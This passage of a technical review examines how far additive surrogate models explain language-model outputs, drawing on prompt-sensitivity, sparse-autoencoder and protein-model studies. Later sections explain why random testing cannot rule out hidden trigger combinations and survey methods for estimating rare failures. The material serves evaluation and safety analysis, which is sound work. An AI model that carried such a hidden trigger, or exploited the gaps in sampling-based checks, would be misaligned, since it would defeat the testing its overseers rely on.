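The additive surrogates that Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted across 16 models explain less of the variance. These fits cover four kinds of input:

| Input | Slots | Options per slot | Coefficients in the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in a list | 10 | 200 | 1,991 |
| Paraphrases of a story's sentences | 20 | 10 | 181 |
| Typing errors in the same story | 20 | 6 | 101 |
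| Values in a block of technical metadata | 12 | 6 | 61 |

The experiments combined each kind of input with three questions: a choice between 5 and 7, a moral question about harming one person to prevent greater harm to five, and whether the model is conscious. This gave 12 settings per model and 192 fits across all models, and each fit used 12,000 random prompts. Of the held-out R² values, 90% were between 0.54 and 0.93.

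Much of the gap between the median of 0.75 and 87.3% arises because testing only two options per slot makes a response look more additive. Suppose "heron" raises the log-odds only when "otter" is in the next slot. If that slot has 200 options, "otter" is rarely there, so "heron" has almost no effect on average and its influence counts as an interaction. If the slot has only two options, "otter" and "newt", "otter" is there half the time, and the test assigns half of the effect to "heron" alone.

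With many equally likely options per slot, the size of this distortion is predictable. Drawing two options per slot splits the variance of an order-k interaction equally, on average, among all 2ᵏ subsets of its slots, including the empty one. Working backwards from the two-option shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on gives

additive share over all options = (w₁ − 2w₂ + 3w₃ − 4w₄ + …) / (w₁ + w₃ + w₅ + …)

For Qwen, the result is between about 0.77 and 0.86, depending on how the 3.2% above order 2 divides among the higher orders. This range is approximate because the formula requires shares pooled over draws, but Boix-Adsera and Tessler report the average share.

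Estimation error lowers the held-out R² further, from 0.77–0.86 to 0.72–0.83. By the regression formula given earlier, fitting 1,991 coefficients to 12,000 prompts increases the unexplained share by about a fifth. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and should reduce this error. A model with Qwen's two-option result could therefore easily have a held-out R² near 0.75 when all 200 animals are included.

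The other three kinds of input have too few coefficients for estimation error to matter, so their differences in fit must come from the inputs themselves. The fit was worse on average for typing errors and better for metadata. But the fit for metadata is weaker evidence that many effects add up, because for the choice between 5 and 7, a single field could account for a large part of the difference between the highest and lowest outputs, and a function of one slot is always additive.

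Boix-Adsera and Tessler use an effective number of slots to measure how widely the effect is spread across slots. This number is (sum of gᵢ)² / (sum of gᵢ²), where gᵢ is slot i's contribution to the predicted difference between the two extremes. It equals the total number of slots if all contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. In their examples it was 9.3 out of 10 for animals, 17.6 out of 20 for paraphrases and 16.9 out of 20 for typing errors, but only 4.0 out of 12 for metadata.

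### Reworded surroundings, extreme combinations and repeated items

To test whether the animals' effects depend on the surrounding text, Boix-Adsera and Tessler wrote the sentence around the list in 16 ways and ran the same 1,000 lists with each wording. They estimated a separate effect for each animal, added up the effects in each list, and regressed the log-odds on the sum. Rewording greatly raised or lowered the log-odds of all lists, but the slopes ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.48 for Llama. They conclude that the animals' effects persist when the sentence is reworded.

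The similar slopes support this conclusion only if the effects were estimated from one wording and tested by regression on the others. If the effects were re-estimated for every wording, the slope would depend mainly on the number of lists and animals, and even random outputs would produce nearly identical slopes. Correlating each animal's effect across wordings would be a more direct check.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also tested combinations whose predicted log-odds were far outside the range of random prompts. The measured log-odds often followed the predictions there too. The gap between the highest and lowest outputs they found averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

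Models that reason before answering need a different procedure, because the log-odds of the final answer can't be read from a single step. Boix-Adsera and Tessler sampled one answer per random prompt, fitted an additive model by logistic regression, and then sampled 100 new answers at each of the two prompt combinations with the most extreme predictions. GPT-5.6-terra gave one answer to the moral question 31% of the time at one extreme and 87% at the other. These results confirm the direction of the combined effect, but two combinations aren't enough to estimate an interaction share.

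Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that, on the number question in eight language models, the additive model generally fitted worse when the same animal could appear more than once in a list. The random lists used for fitting never contained repeats, so they gave no information about how a second mention changes the effect of the first.

### Adjectives that reverse each other's effects

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) gives the clearest report of non-additive effects from prompt wording. It estimated Shapley values for 100 adjectives based on their effect on performance on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A few adjectives had disproportionately large effects, and the direction of an adjective's effect depended on its grammatical role and position. In gpt-4o-mini, adjectives amplified, weakened or reversed one another's effects. The smaller model phi-3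 responded more literally.

Malmqvist suggests that prompts become harder to predict as models grow. But gpt-4o-mini and phi-3 come from different developers and differ in more than size, so comparing them can't establish this.

The output also matters, because accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong. Suppose adjectives A and B have exactly additive effects on the log-odds of the correct answer to two questions. A adds 2 on the first question and subtracts 2 on the second, while B adds 3 and subtracts 2:

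| Adjectives in the prompt | Log-odds, question 1 | Log-odds, question 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 3 | 50% |
| A | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| A and B | 4 | −1 | 50% |

A raises accuracy by 50 points on its own and lowers it by 50 points when B is present. The log-odds of each question have no interaction, but accuracy is an XOR of A and B, with an interaction share of 100%. With thousands of questions, the distortion would usually be less extreme. Because an effect on accuracy can change sign even when the log-odds are additive, Malmqvist's result does not contradict the animal experiment. It is, however, a reason not to use an additive model to predict benchmark scores.

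### Interactions among the words of a question

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied the log-odds of the correct answer against everything else, which is much closer to the output Boix-Adsera and Tessler used. They masked words in multiple-choice questions and their answer options, but not in the surrounding template, such as the word "Answers" and the option letters. They used the outputs for all combinations of masked words to calculate AND interactions, which affect the output only when all their words are visible, and OR interactions, which affect it when at least one is visible.

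The largest 3% to 5% of the AND and OR interactions closely reproduced the outputs. This set of interactions is sparse but far from additive. Ten words give 2,048 AND and OR terms, so 3% is about 61, and at most 20 of those can be single-word terms.

Qin and colleagues then made small formatting changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

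Across the whole dataset, when a formatting change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed between half and double their original size. Most large interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

The study summarizes this instability in a score. For each large interaction, it divides the absolute change by the average of the two absolute values, then averages the results over all large interactions. The score ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a reversed sign. The 50 models tested scored between 1.27 and 1.75. For a single interaction, a score of 1.27 means that its size grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

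These scores are compatible with the finding that rewording mostly shifts all outputs by the same amount, because the two analyses measure stability differently. The score measures relative change and gives all interactions above a threshold equal weight, so it can be high even if the changes add little to the variance of the output.

Interactions among many words are the least stable, which is one of the main results, but this is partly due to the choice of expansion. AND interactions are Möbius coefficients, which become noisier as their order rises, so small independent changes in the outputs would disturb interactions among many words the most. Real formatting changes probably affect similar masked texts in similar ways, which would make the difference between orders smaller, but instability would still increase somewhat with order because of how the coefficients are calculated.

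Qin and colleagues found more stable interactions in larger models, in instruction-tuned rather than base models, and when the prompt included worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, had less stable interactions than ordinary models, even with a similar number of active parameters. Most of the improvement in stability was in interactions among few words. Both models in the animal experiment were instruction-tuned, so their results may not apply to base models.

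### Weighted averages in attention

Additive surrogates also face a theoretical objection. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann et al., 2024) argues that transformers cannot easily represent additive models. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a word's contribution depends on which other words are present.

How much this matters depends on whether the analyst deletes words or swaps them. Consider a single attention step that gives equal weight to eleven words. Ten have the value 1 and can be deleted, and one has the value 0 and always stays. If K of the ten remain, the output is

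K / (K + 1)

Each additional word raises the output by less than the previous one, and interactions account for 24% of the variance. If the analyst instead replaces each of the ten words with a word of value 0 that gets the same weight, there are always eleven words, and the output is K/11, which is exactly additive.

Swaps create interactions when the two options receive different weights. Suppose there are ten slots and no fixed word, and the option with value 1 gets three times the weight of the option with value 0. If K slots hold the option with value 1, the output is 3K/(10 + 2K), and interactions account for about 5% of the variance. A transformer that cannot represent an additive function exactly can therefore still respond almost additively to swaps. Many layers of attention could produce much larger interactions, so this example explains only why the theoretical argument and the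 measured 87.3% are compatible.

### Protein language models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists are particularly interested in interactions in these models because the effect of one mutation often depends on others. In *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) ran 228 Fourier analyses of one such model, ESM2, at various sites in three proteins. They classified the results by sparsity and by ruggedness, a measure of how irregularly the output changes between similar sequences. The results fell into three main regions, and sparse Fourier methods worked better in two of them than in the third.

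Ten sites with 20 possible amino acids each give about 10¹³ sequences. From 7 million of them, Tsui and Aghazadeh recovered interactions that predicted the model's output with an R² of 0.72 in a sparser case and 0.66 in a denser one. These surrogates include high-order interactions but leave about 30% of the variance unexplained, whereas single slots and pairs explain over 95% in the animal experiment. Some of the unexplained variance may be due to estimation error, and the R² doesn't show how well an additive model would do. It also isn't comparable with a two-option result, because each site has 20 options.

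More recent evidence from a different kind of protein model is closer to the animal experiment. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX to analyse two scores for generated proteins and found that low-order terms accounted for most of the recovered variance. The search allowed at most five inputs per interaction, so it could not have found larger ones. Each evaluation was estimated from 64 samples, and the surrogates fitted one score less well than the other, perhaps because it was noisier.

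### Task, type of input or method

The results on language models differ in at least three ways at once:

| Study | What changes | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler, two options | Animals unrelated to the question | Log-odds | 87.3% at order 1 in Qwen |
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler, all options | Unrelated animals, wording, typing errors or metadata | Log-odds | Median additive R² of 0.75 |
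| Kang and colleagues, film reviews | Masked words of the review | Score for "positive" | Additive R² of 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Kang and colleagues, questions about a text | Masked words or sentences needed for the answer | Likelihood of the original answer | Additive R² of 0.29 to 0.53 |
| Malmqvist | Adjectives in the prompt | Accuracy | Some effects reverse |
| Qin and colleagues | Masked words of the question | Log-odds | Many large interactions, most of them unstable |

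Differences in method alone can explain the conflict with Malmqvist, as the example of two questions shows, and part of the conflict with Qin and colleagues. But they can't explain everything, because Kang and colleagues measured the R² of additive regressions, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler did, and found much lower values when models had to answer questions from a partly masked text.

The relevance of the inputs is a more likely reason. The effect of masking a sentence often depends on which other sentences are visible, because the answer may require two facts together. The answer doesn't depend in this way on an animal in an unrelated list. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also got a better fit for metadata than for typing errors with the same models, questions and output scale, so the type of input makes a difference too.

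Irrelevant inputs also tend to have small effects, and small effects combine more additively. If the output depends smoothly on the inputs, halving every change halves the single-input coefficients but reduces the pair coefficients to about a quarter. The ratio of pair variance to single-input variance also falls to about a quarter. An interaction share of 20% would drop to about 6% if all interactions were between pairs. Many smooth functions should therefore respond additively to weak inputs, even without a special mechanism for adding up evidence.

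An experiment could separate these explanations by swapping relevant and irrelevant words in the same prompts, measuring log-odds in both cases, and comparing groups of words with similar average effects. If relevant words still interacted more, effect size alone could not explain the difference.

### The same test on internal features

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested additivity inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activity at one layer as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features add by design at that layer, but later layers can combine them in any way.

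For each prompt, Ma and colleagues treated the 16 most active features as on/off switches. They removed a random subset of these features, half of them on average, left all other activity unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted additive and pairwise models to 256 of the results, and tested the fits on the other 128. Their SAE additivity residual is the share of the variance that a fitted model leaves unexplained, so the residual of the additive (first-order) model estimates the share due to interactions.

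The main tests covered six tasks in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts for each task in each model. The tasks included copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. The output was usually the difference between two answers' scores before conversion to probabilities, which equals their log-odds. The median interaction share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, lower than the 12.7% for animals in Qwen.

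Interaction shares were usually higher at earlier layers, where the features still have to pass through more of the network. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the median share was 27% at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the share in eight of nine comparisons, which is consistent with the argument about weak inputs.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the choice of SAE features matters by replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures had the same total and covered the same set of directions in the model's activity. Their median interaction share was higher than that of the original features in all 18 combinations of model and task. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 12.0% for the mixtures and 2.2% for the original features. The smallest difference was in a number-comparison task in the same model, with 6.6%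 for the mixtures and 6.5% for the original features.

This control shows that additivity depends on how the analyst divides up the activity, but it doesn't establish that SAE features combine more additively in general. If one feature has almost all the effect on the answer, the response is nearly additive however nonlinear the later layers are. A random mixture spreads that effect over several switches, which can then interact. Comparing the effective number of contributing features before and after mixing would help to distinguish features that combine additively from a single dominant feature.

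Pairwise models gave better predictions in every combination, but there was little room for improvement. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse predictions in all 18 combinations.

The held-out results understate how much pairs contribute. A pairwise model with 16 features has 137 coefficients, and the regression formula predicts that fitting it to only 256 subsets more than doubles the share of variance it leaves unexplained. The formula also predicts that this share would be 20% higher with 224 subsets than with 256, and Ma and colleagues observed a difference of about 21%. They warn against treating the pairwise residual as a precise estimate. For the number-comparison task in Gemma, pairs appeared to explain only 28% of the variance left by the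 additive model, but correcting the additive and pairwise fits for the limited number of subsets raises this to roughly 65%.

Interactions were much larger in a second experiment on steering, which adds features to the model's activity instead of removing ones already there. Ma and colleagues used 16 published steering directions, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They tested 1,024 combinations, half for fitting and half for evaluation:

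| | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance on new combinations | 64% | 39% |
| The same, corrected for estimation error | 62% | 29% |
| Rank correlation with measured accuracy | 0.587 | 0.779 |

Several differences could explain the weaker additive fit. The accuracy measure has a cutoff. The directions are also applied at different layers, so later ones act on activity that earlier ones have already changed. And the model may respond differently to adding features than to removing its own. Repeating the experiment with the log-odds of the correct answers would show how much of the weaker fit is due to the cutoff.

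The results also varied by subject. The additive model left 22% of the variance unexplained for engineering questions and 92% for chemistry. In five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics, the pairwise model had a larger error on new combinations than the additive model. After correcting for estimation error, the pairwise model has the smaller error in all five, so these subjects probably have real pairwise interactions that 512 combinations were too few to estimate well.

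The additive model also fit worse with more steering directions, leaving 26% of the variance unexplained with 6 directions and 79% with 20. But in the animal experiment, lists of 10, 12 and 14 gave similar results.

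## What a rapid decay of higher-order effects does and does not justify

In the animal test, a surrogate with only 56 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients (the constant, the ten single effects and the 45 pairs) reproduces 96.8% of the variance in Qwen's log-odds. Besides allowing such a short description, a rapid decay limits the surrogate's average squared error and shows that single effects depend little on the other inputs. It gives much weaker assurance about extreme or rare combinations, and about inputs that occur with different probabilities from those used in the analysis.

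### Average effects and individual cases

Every function has average effects, however strong its interactions. Fourier coefficients describe a function's average-case behaviour (Bun 2022, *Lecture Notes 2*). Decay matters when an analyst applies these averages to individual cases.

The half-change from switching input i on averages to its order-1 coefficient but varies with the settings of the other inputs. Its variance is the influence of i minus the squared order-1 coefficient. Adding this up over all inputs gives

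2 · (weight at order 2) + 3 · (weight at order 3) + …

For Qwen, the sum is 2 × 0.095 + 3 × 0.032 = 0.286 if everything above order 2 is at order 3. Dividing this equally among ten slots gives each slot's half-change a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.30, in units of the standard deviation of the log-odds. If the variation is roughly normal, swapping the animal in a typical slot has the opposite of its usual effect in about 4% of lists. For a slot with a third of the typical effect and the same interactions, this happens in 28% of lists.

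Without a measurement of this kind, feature scores can be a poor guide to individual cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input) cannot be used to reliably infer what a model would do if its inputs changed. The theorem covers any moderately rich family of models, including neural networks. In experiments, both methods performed close to random guessing when used to identify which changes would reverse a decision or which spurious features a network relied on. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

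An analyst who has measured the interaction share and found it small knows more about the network than that theorem assumes. The single effects then accurately predict most of the individual changes that the test included.

### A large order-1 share and a fast decay

The size of the order-1 share determines how well an additive model fits. The decay after order 1 determines how much pairs would help. Two invented profiles show that one can be favourable without the other:

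| Profile | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 and above | Typical error of additive model | Typical error of pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ten animals | 87.3% | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mostly pairs | 30% | 68% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Additive with a long tail | 87% | 1% | 12% | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the output. In the second profile, an additive model is nearly useless, but the pairwise model predicts better than it does for Qwen. In the third, the additive model fits as well as it does for Qwen, but adding all the pairs barely reduces the error.

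We can infer little about how well an additive model fits from exponential decay alone. If each order's share of the variance is half that of the order before, the decay is exponential, but interactions account for about half the variance, and a model that includes pairwise interactions still leaves about a quarter unexplained.

### Typical errors, answers and rankings

The average squared error also limits how often large errors occur. If a surrogate leaves a share r of the variance unexplained, it can miss by more than t standard deviations of the model's output on at most a fraction r/t² of the combinations. For Qwen's additive model, the error can exceed one standard deviation on at most 12.7% of lists and two on at most 3.2%. If the errors are roughly normal, about 0.5% exceed one standard deviation of the output.

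How often such errors change the predicted answer depends on how far the average log-odds are from zero. Suppose the log-odds are roughly normally distributed. If they average zero, so that the network favours neither answer, the additive model predicts the wrong answer for 11.6% of lists and the pairwise model for 5.7%. If the average is two standard deviations from zero, the additive model is wrong for only 1% to 2% of lists, because few lists have log-odds near zero, where the answer changes.

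Ma and colleagues prove a similar limit for rankings. They compare random combinations in pairs and weight each pair by the squared difference between its true outputs. The ordering error is the fraction of the total weight on pairs that the surrogate orders wrongly. This error can't exceed the share of variance that the surrogate leaves unexplained, because the surrogate reverses a pair only if its error in predicting the difference is at least as large as the true difference.

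This limit is conservative. If outputs and predictions were jointly normal, a residual of 12.7% would give an ordering error of only 1.0%. The same calculation agrees well with the MMLU-Pro steering experiment. For the additive model, which left 64% of the variance unexplained, it gives an ordering error of 14.3%, and Ma and colleagues measured 14.4%. For the pairwise model, which left 39% unexplained, it gives 5.9%, and they measured 6.1%.

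They also tested how much ranking errors matter when someone uses the surrogate to choose the best of 128 held-out feature subsets. In the main experiments, the additive model's choice fell short of the best subset by an average of 2.7% of the range between best and worst, and the pairwise model's by 0.5%. Both models are good enough for many selection tasks, although the best of 128 random subsets is much less extreme than the best of all 65,536.

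### Extreme inputs

With an additive surrogate, the analyst can find the combination with the highest predicted output by choosing the better option in each slot separately. If Qwen's ten single effects were equal in size, each coefficient would be √(0.873/10), or 0.295 standard deviations, and the additive part would peak at 2.95 standard deviations.

The 45 pairs have only 9.5% of the variance, but at that combination they could all push in the same direction. If their coefficients are equal, they add 45 × √(0.095/45), or 2.07 standard deviations. In general, m coefficients with a total weight of w can add up to at most √(mw). This limit rises with the number of inputs, and it rises faster for higher orders because they have more terms:

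| Inputs | Additive part at its highest | Most that pairs can add | Most that triples can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.95 | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 6.04 |
| 50 | 6.61 | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 9.34 | 21.7 | 71.9 |

The table keeps Qwen's shares fixed and assigns all of the 3.2% above order 2 to triples. The additive part grows as √n, the limit for pairs roughly as n, and the limit for triples roughly as n^1.5. With 20 or more inputs, the pairs could outweigh the single effects at the extreme, despite having about a ninth of the variance.

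The worst case requires the interactions to all shift the output in the same direction. If the signs of the pair coefficients are unrelated to the extreme combination, most of the pair effects cancel, and together they typically shift the output by 0.31 standard deviations, the same as at any other combination. But interactions do shift the output in the same direction when a network applies a nonlinear function to an additive total. In (x₁ + … + xₙ)², for example, every pair has a coefficient of +2.

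Low order also limits how often extreme outputs occur. O’Donnell proves that if a function has mean zero and no terms above order k, the fraction of combinations at least t standard deviations from zero is at most

exp(−(k/2e) · t^(2/k))

where e is 2.718 and t is at least (2e)^(k/2). For an additive function and t = 10, this is about 1 in 100 million. For a pairwise function it is only 2.5%. *Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009) shows with powers of x₁ + … + xₙ that no general bound can fall at a faster rate in t. With many inputs, a sum of equal pair products exceeds ten standard deviations on about 1 combination in 10,000.

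The best evidence about extremes therefore comes from running the network on them, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler did, and comparing the output at each end with its own prediction. Checking only the gap between the two ends can miss interactions. In a two-option test, the combination with the lowest additive prediction is the opposite of the one with the highest, so pair effects have the same value at both and cancel in the gap. In the worst case for ten inputs, the additive model predicts +2.95 and −2.95, while the outputs are +5.02 and −0.88, so the predicted and actual gaps are both 5.90.

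Checking the predicted extremes doesn't show that they are the true extremes. When pairs interact, the best option in one slot depends on the options chosen in the others, so finding the maximum can require searching over whole combinations.

### Rare combinations

A network's log-odds might jump by 10 when 20 particular inputs all take particular values. If each input independently takes its value half the time, this happens in 1 of 1,048,576 combinations. The jump adds 10² / 1,048,576 to the variance, which is less than 0.0001. A sample of 12,000 random combinations has a 98.9% chance of not including that combination, in which case the additive fit would look the same with or without the jump.

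More precise estimates of the low-order coefficients would not help, because O'Donnell's level-k inequalities limit the low-order weight of any rare event. For an event with probability α, the weight at order 1 is at most 2α² ln(1/α), while the variance is about α. If α is 1 in 1,048,576, order 1 accounts for less than 0.003% of the variance, and orders 1 and 2 together account for less than 0.2%.

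A small share of variance at high orders doesn't rule out a trigger, meaning a single combination of inputs that changes the output sharply. With 20 inputs and 3.2% of the variance above order 2, one such combination could deviate by about 183 standard deviations without exceeding that share.

If random runs show no jump, they only put an upper limit on its probability. After 12,000 such runs, the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 4,000. An analyst needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million combination. With only ten inputs, the analyst can run all 1,024 combinations and rule out a trigger among them, but the result still doesn't cover options or parts of the prompt that never varied.

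A rare failure matters more when people use the model more often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. Training can leave failures on a few rare inputs because it minimizes the average error.

### Targeted searches for rare failures

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton (2024) do this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by drawing inputs from a distribution that favours the event and weighting each occurrence by the input's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose an analyst suspects the 20-input trigger and gives each required value a probability of 90% instead of 50%. The trigger then appears in 12% of runs, and each occurrence has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 0.0000078.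 Multiplying the two gives the correct probability, about one in a million.

It is hard to know which values to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's methods weights each token by its average linear effect on the output. They warn that it may fail when the output depends on interactions, such as whether the last two tokens are the same. In the trigger example, each required value has an order-1 coefficient of about 0.00001, which is far too small to guide a search. Another of their methods scores whole inputs and moves between them in a random walk, so it can use interactions.

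Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and methods that extrapolate from the distribution of a network's internal activity or output scores. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimate used 65,536 runs, and the true values came from about 4.3 billion random runs. Importance sampling generally beat extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails if it can't find any input that produces the output.

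Newer methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* writes it as a product of the probabilities of more common steps, defined by rising levels of a score. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each would give one in a million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partial texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, based on the model's internal representations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks.

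These staged methods need some sign that the event is getting closer. If a trigger leaves the output unchanged until all 20 inputs are in place, the output gives no such sign even when 19 are in place. Internal representations might give one, but an analyst can't assume that they do.

### Changed distributions

Some combinations may be much more common in use than in the test. The mean squared error in use is the average, under the test distribution, of each combination's squared error times the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test. It therefore can't exceed the mean squared error in the test times the largest such ratio.

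If every input is on with probability p instead of one half, the largest ratio is (2p)ⁿ for p above one half. Starting from Qwen's error of 12.7%, this gives the following limits, as multiples of the original variance:

| Probability that each input is on | Limit with 10 inputs | Limit with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 7.3 | 422 |
| 90% | 45 | about 16,000 |

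A limit above 1 is of little use because it allows an error larger than the output's original variance. The actual error usually grows less than the limit allows. For ten inputs at 90%, equal pair terms with an original mean square of 0.095 would have a new mean square of 2.2, compared with a limit of 34. That is still a 23-fold increase, and an additive model that ignores the pairs would predict very badly.

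The analyst can also estimate the new error by reweighting the old runs with these probability ratios, but this works only when the two distributions overlap substantially. With ten inputs, 12,000 uniform runs are about as informative as 8,100 direct runs at 60%, but only 85 at 90%. With 20 inputs at 90%, they are less informative than a single direct run.

Guarantees about extreme outputs also weaken. *Local limit theorems for subgraph counts* (2020) restates O'Donnell's result for inputs that take their rarer value with probability λ. For pairwise functions, the bound applies only to outputs of at least 2e/λ standard deviations. This threshold is 54 when λ is 10%, compared with 5.4 for the uniform version above.

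If a combination had probability zero in the test, as lists with repeated animals did in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit. Wu and Hilton point out that rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution changes, especially if an adversary chooses the new one. For example, a user who knows the 20-input trigger can produce it every time.

### Additive behaviour and internal mechanism

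An additive response does not show that a network adds its inputs internally. With two-valued inputs, any function of a single input looks linear, since a straight line fits any two points. A network could also multiply the odds by a separate factor for each input, which would make its log-odds exactly additive.

Interactions inside the network can cancel too. Suppose one part computes x₁ + x₁x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁x₂, and the network adds the results. The output is x₁ + x₂, but switching off either part leaves an x₁x₂ term in the output. We therefore can't use a test on the inputs to predict how the network will respond to changes in its internal parts.

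Ma and colleagues prove that the additive residual is zero if the rest of the network is linear, apart from a constant, over the tested states. A zero residual doesn't prove that the rest of the network is linear, because nonlinear parts of it can cancel out. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that aggregating many cues may be a core step in language models, but say they have no mechanistic explanation for the additivity they measured.

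### From irrelevant wording to reasoning

A fast decay over irrelevant animals also doesn't predict a fast decay over the facts in a reasoning problem, because the task itself can require interactions. Suppose the correct yes-or-no answer is the XOR of three statements in the prompt, each true half the time. If a model answers correctly on 95% of the combinations, the Fourier coefficient of the three statements together has absolute value 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so at least 81% of the squared weight of its answer is at order 3. A model whose answers were nearly additive in the statements could not be this accurate.

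Combining facts produces a similar problem. If the answer changes only when all the necessary facts are visible, the response is an AND, and its order-1 share is 43% for three facts and 16% for five.

Kang and colleagues measured a low additive R² on question answering, which is consistent with this argument. To explain a reasoning task, an analyst has to vary the facts that the task depends on.

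### Matching the evidence to the use

Many uses need only average accuracy. Someone estimating how a rewording will change a model's answers across thousands of ordinary prompts can tolerate a few large errors, and a held-out R² directly measures the accuracy they need. Any analysis based on random samples, Boolean or otherwise, also fails to exclude triggers, because a sample that never contains a combination can't show what the network does with it.

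The remaining risks can justify separate checks, some of which take little computation. Running the network on the inputs with the most extreme predictions might take a few hundred runs, on top of the 12,000 used for the fit. Reweighting the existing runs to a new input distribution requires no new runs if that distribution is close to the old one. Ruling out a deliberate trigger is much harder, and for more than about 20 inputs it usually requires a formal proof about the network.

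| Use | Evidence needed | What a rapid decay contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking features by average effect | Order-1 coefficients with errors smaller than the gaps between them | Shows how often the average effect also holds in individual cases |
| Predicting typical outputs | Held-out R² on combinations drawn as they will occur in use | Limits the average squared error of a low-order surrogate |
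| Finding extremes | Network outputs at both predicted extremes, plus a search that allows for interactions | Suggests where to start the search |
| Excluding triggers | Every combination of the relevant inputs, or a formal proof; random runs only limit how often a trigger occurs | Almost nothing |
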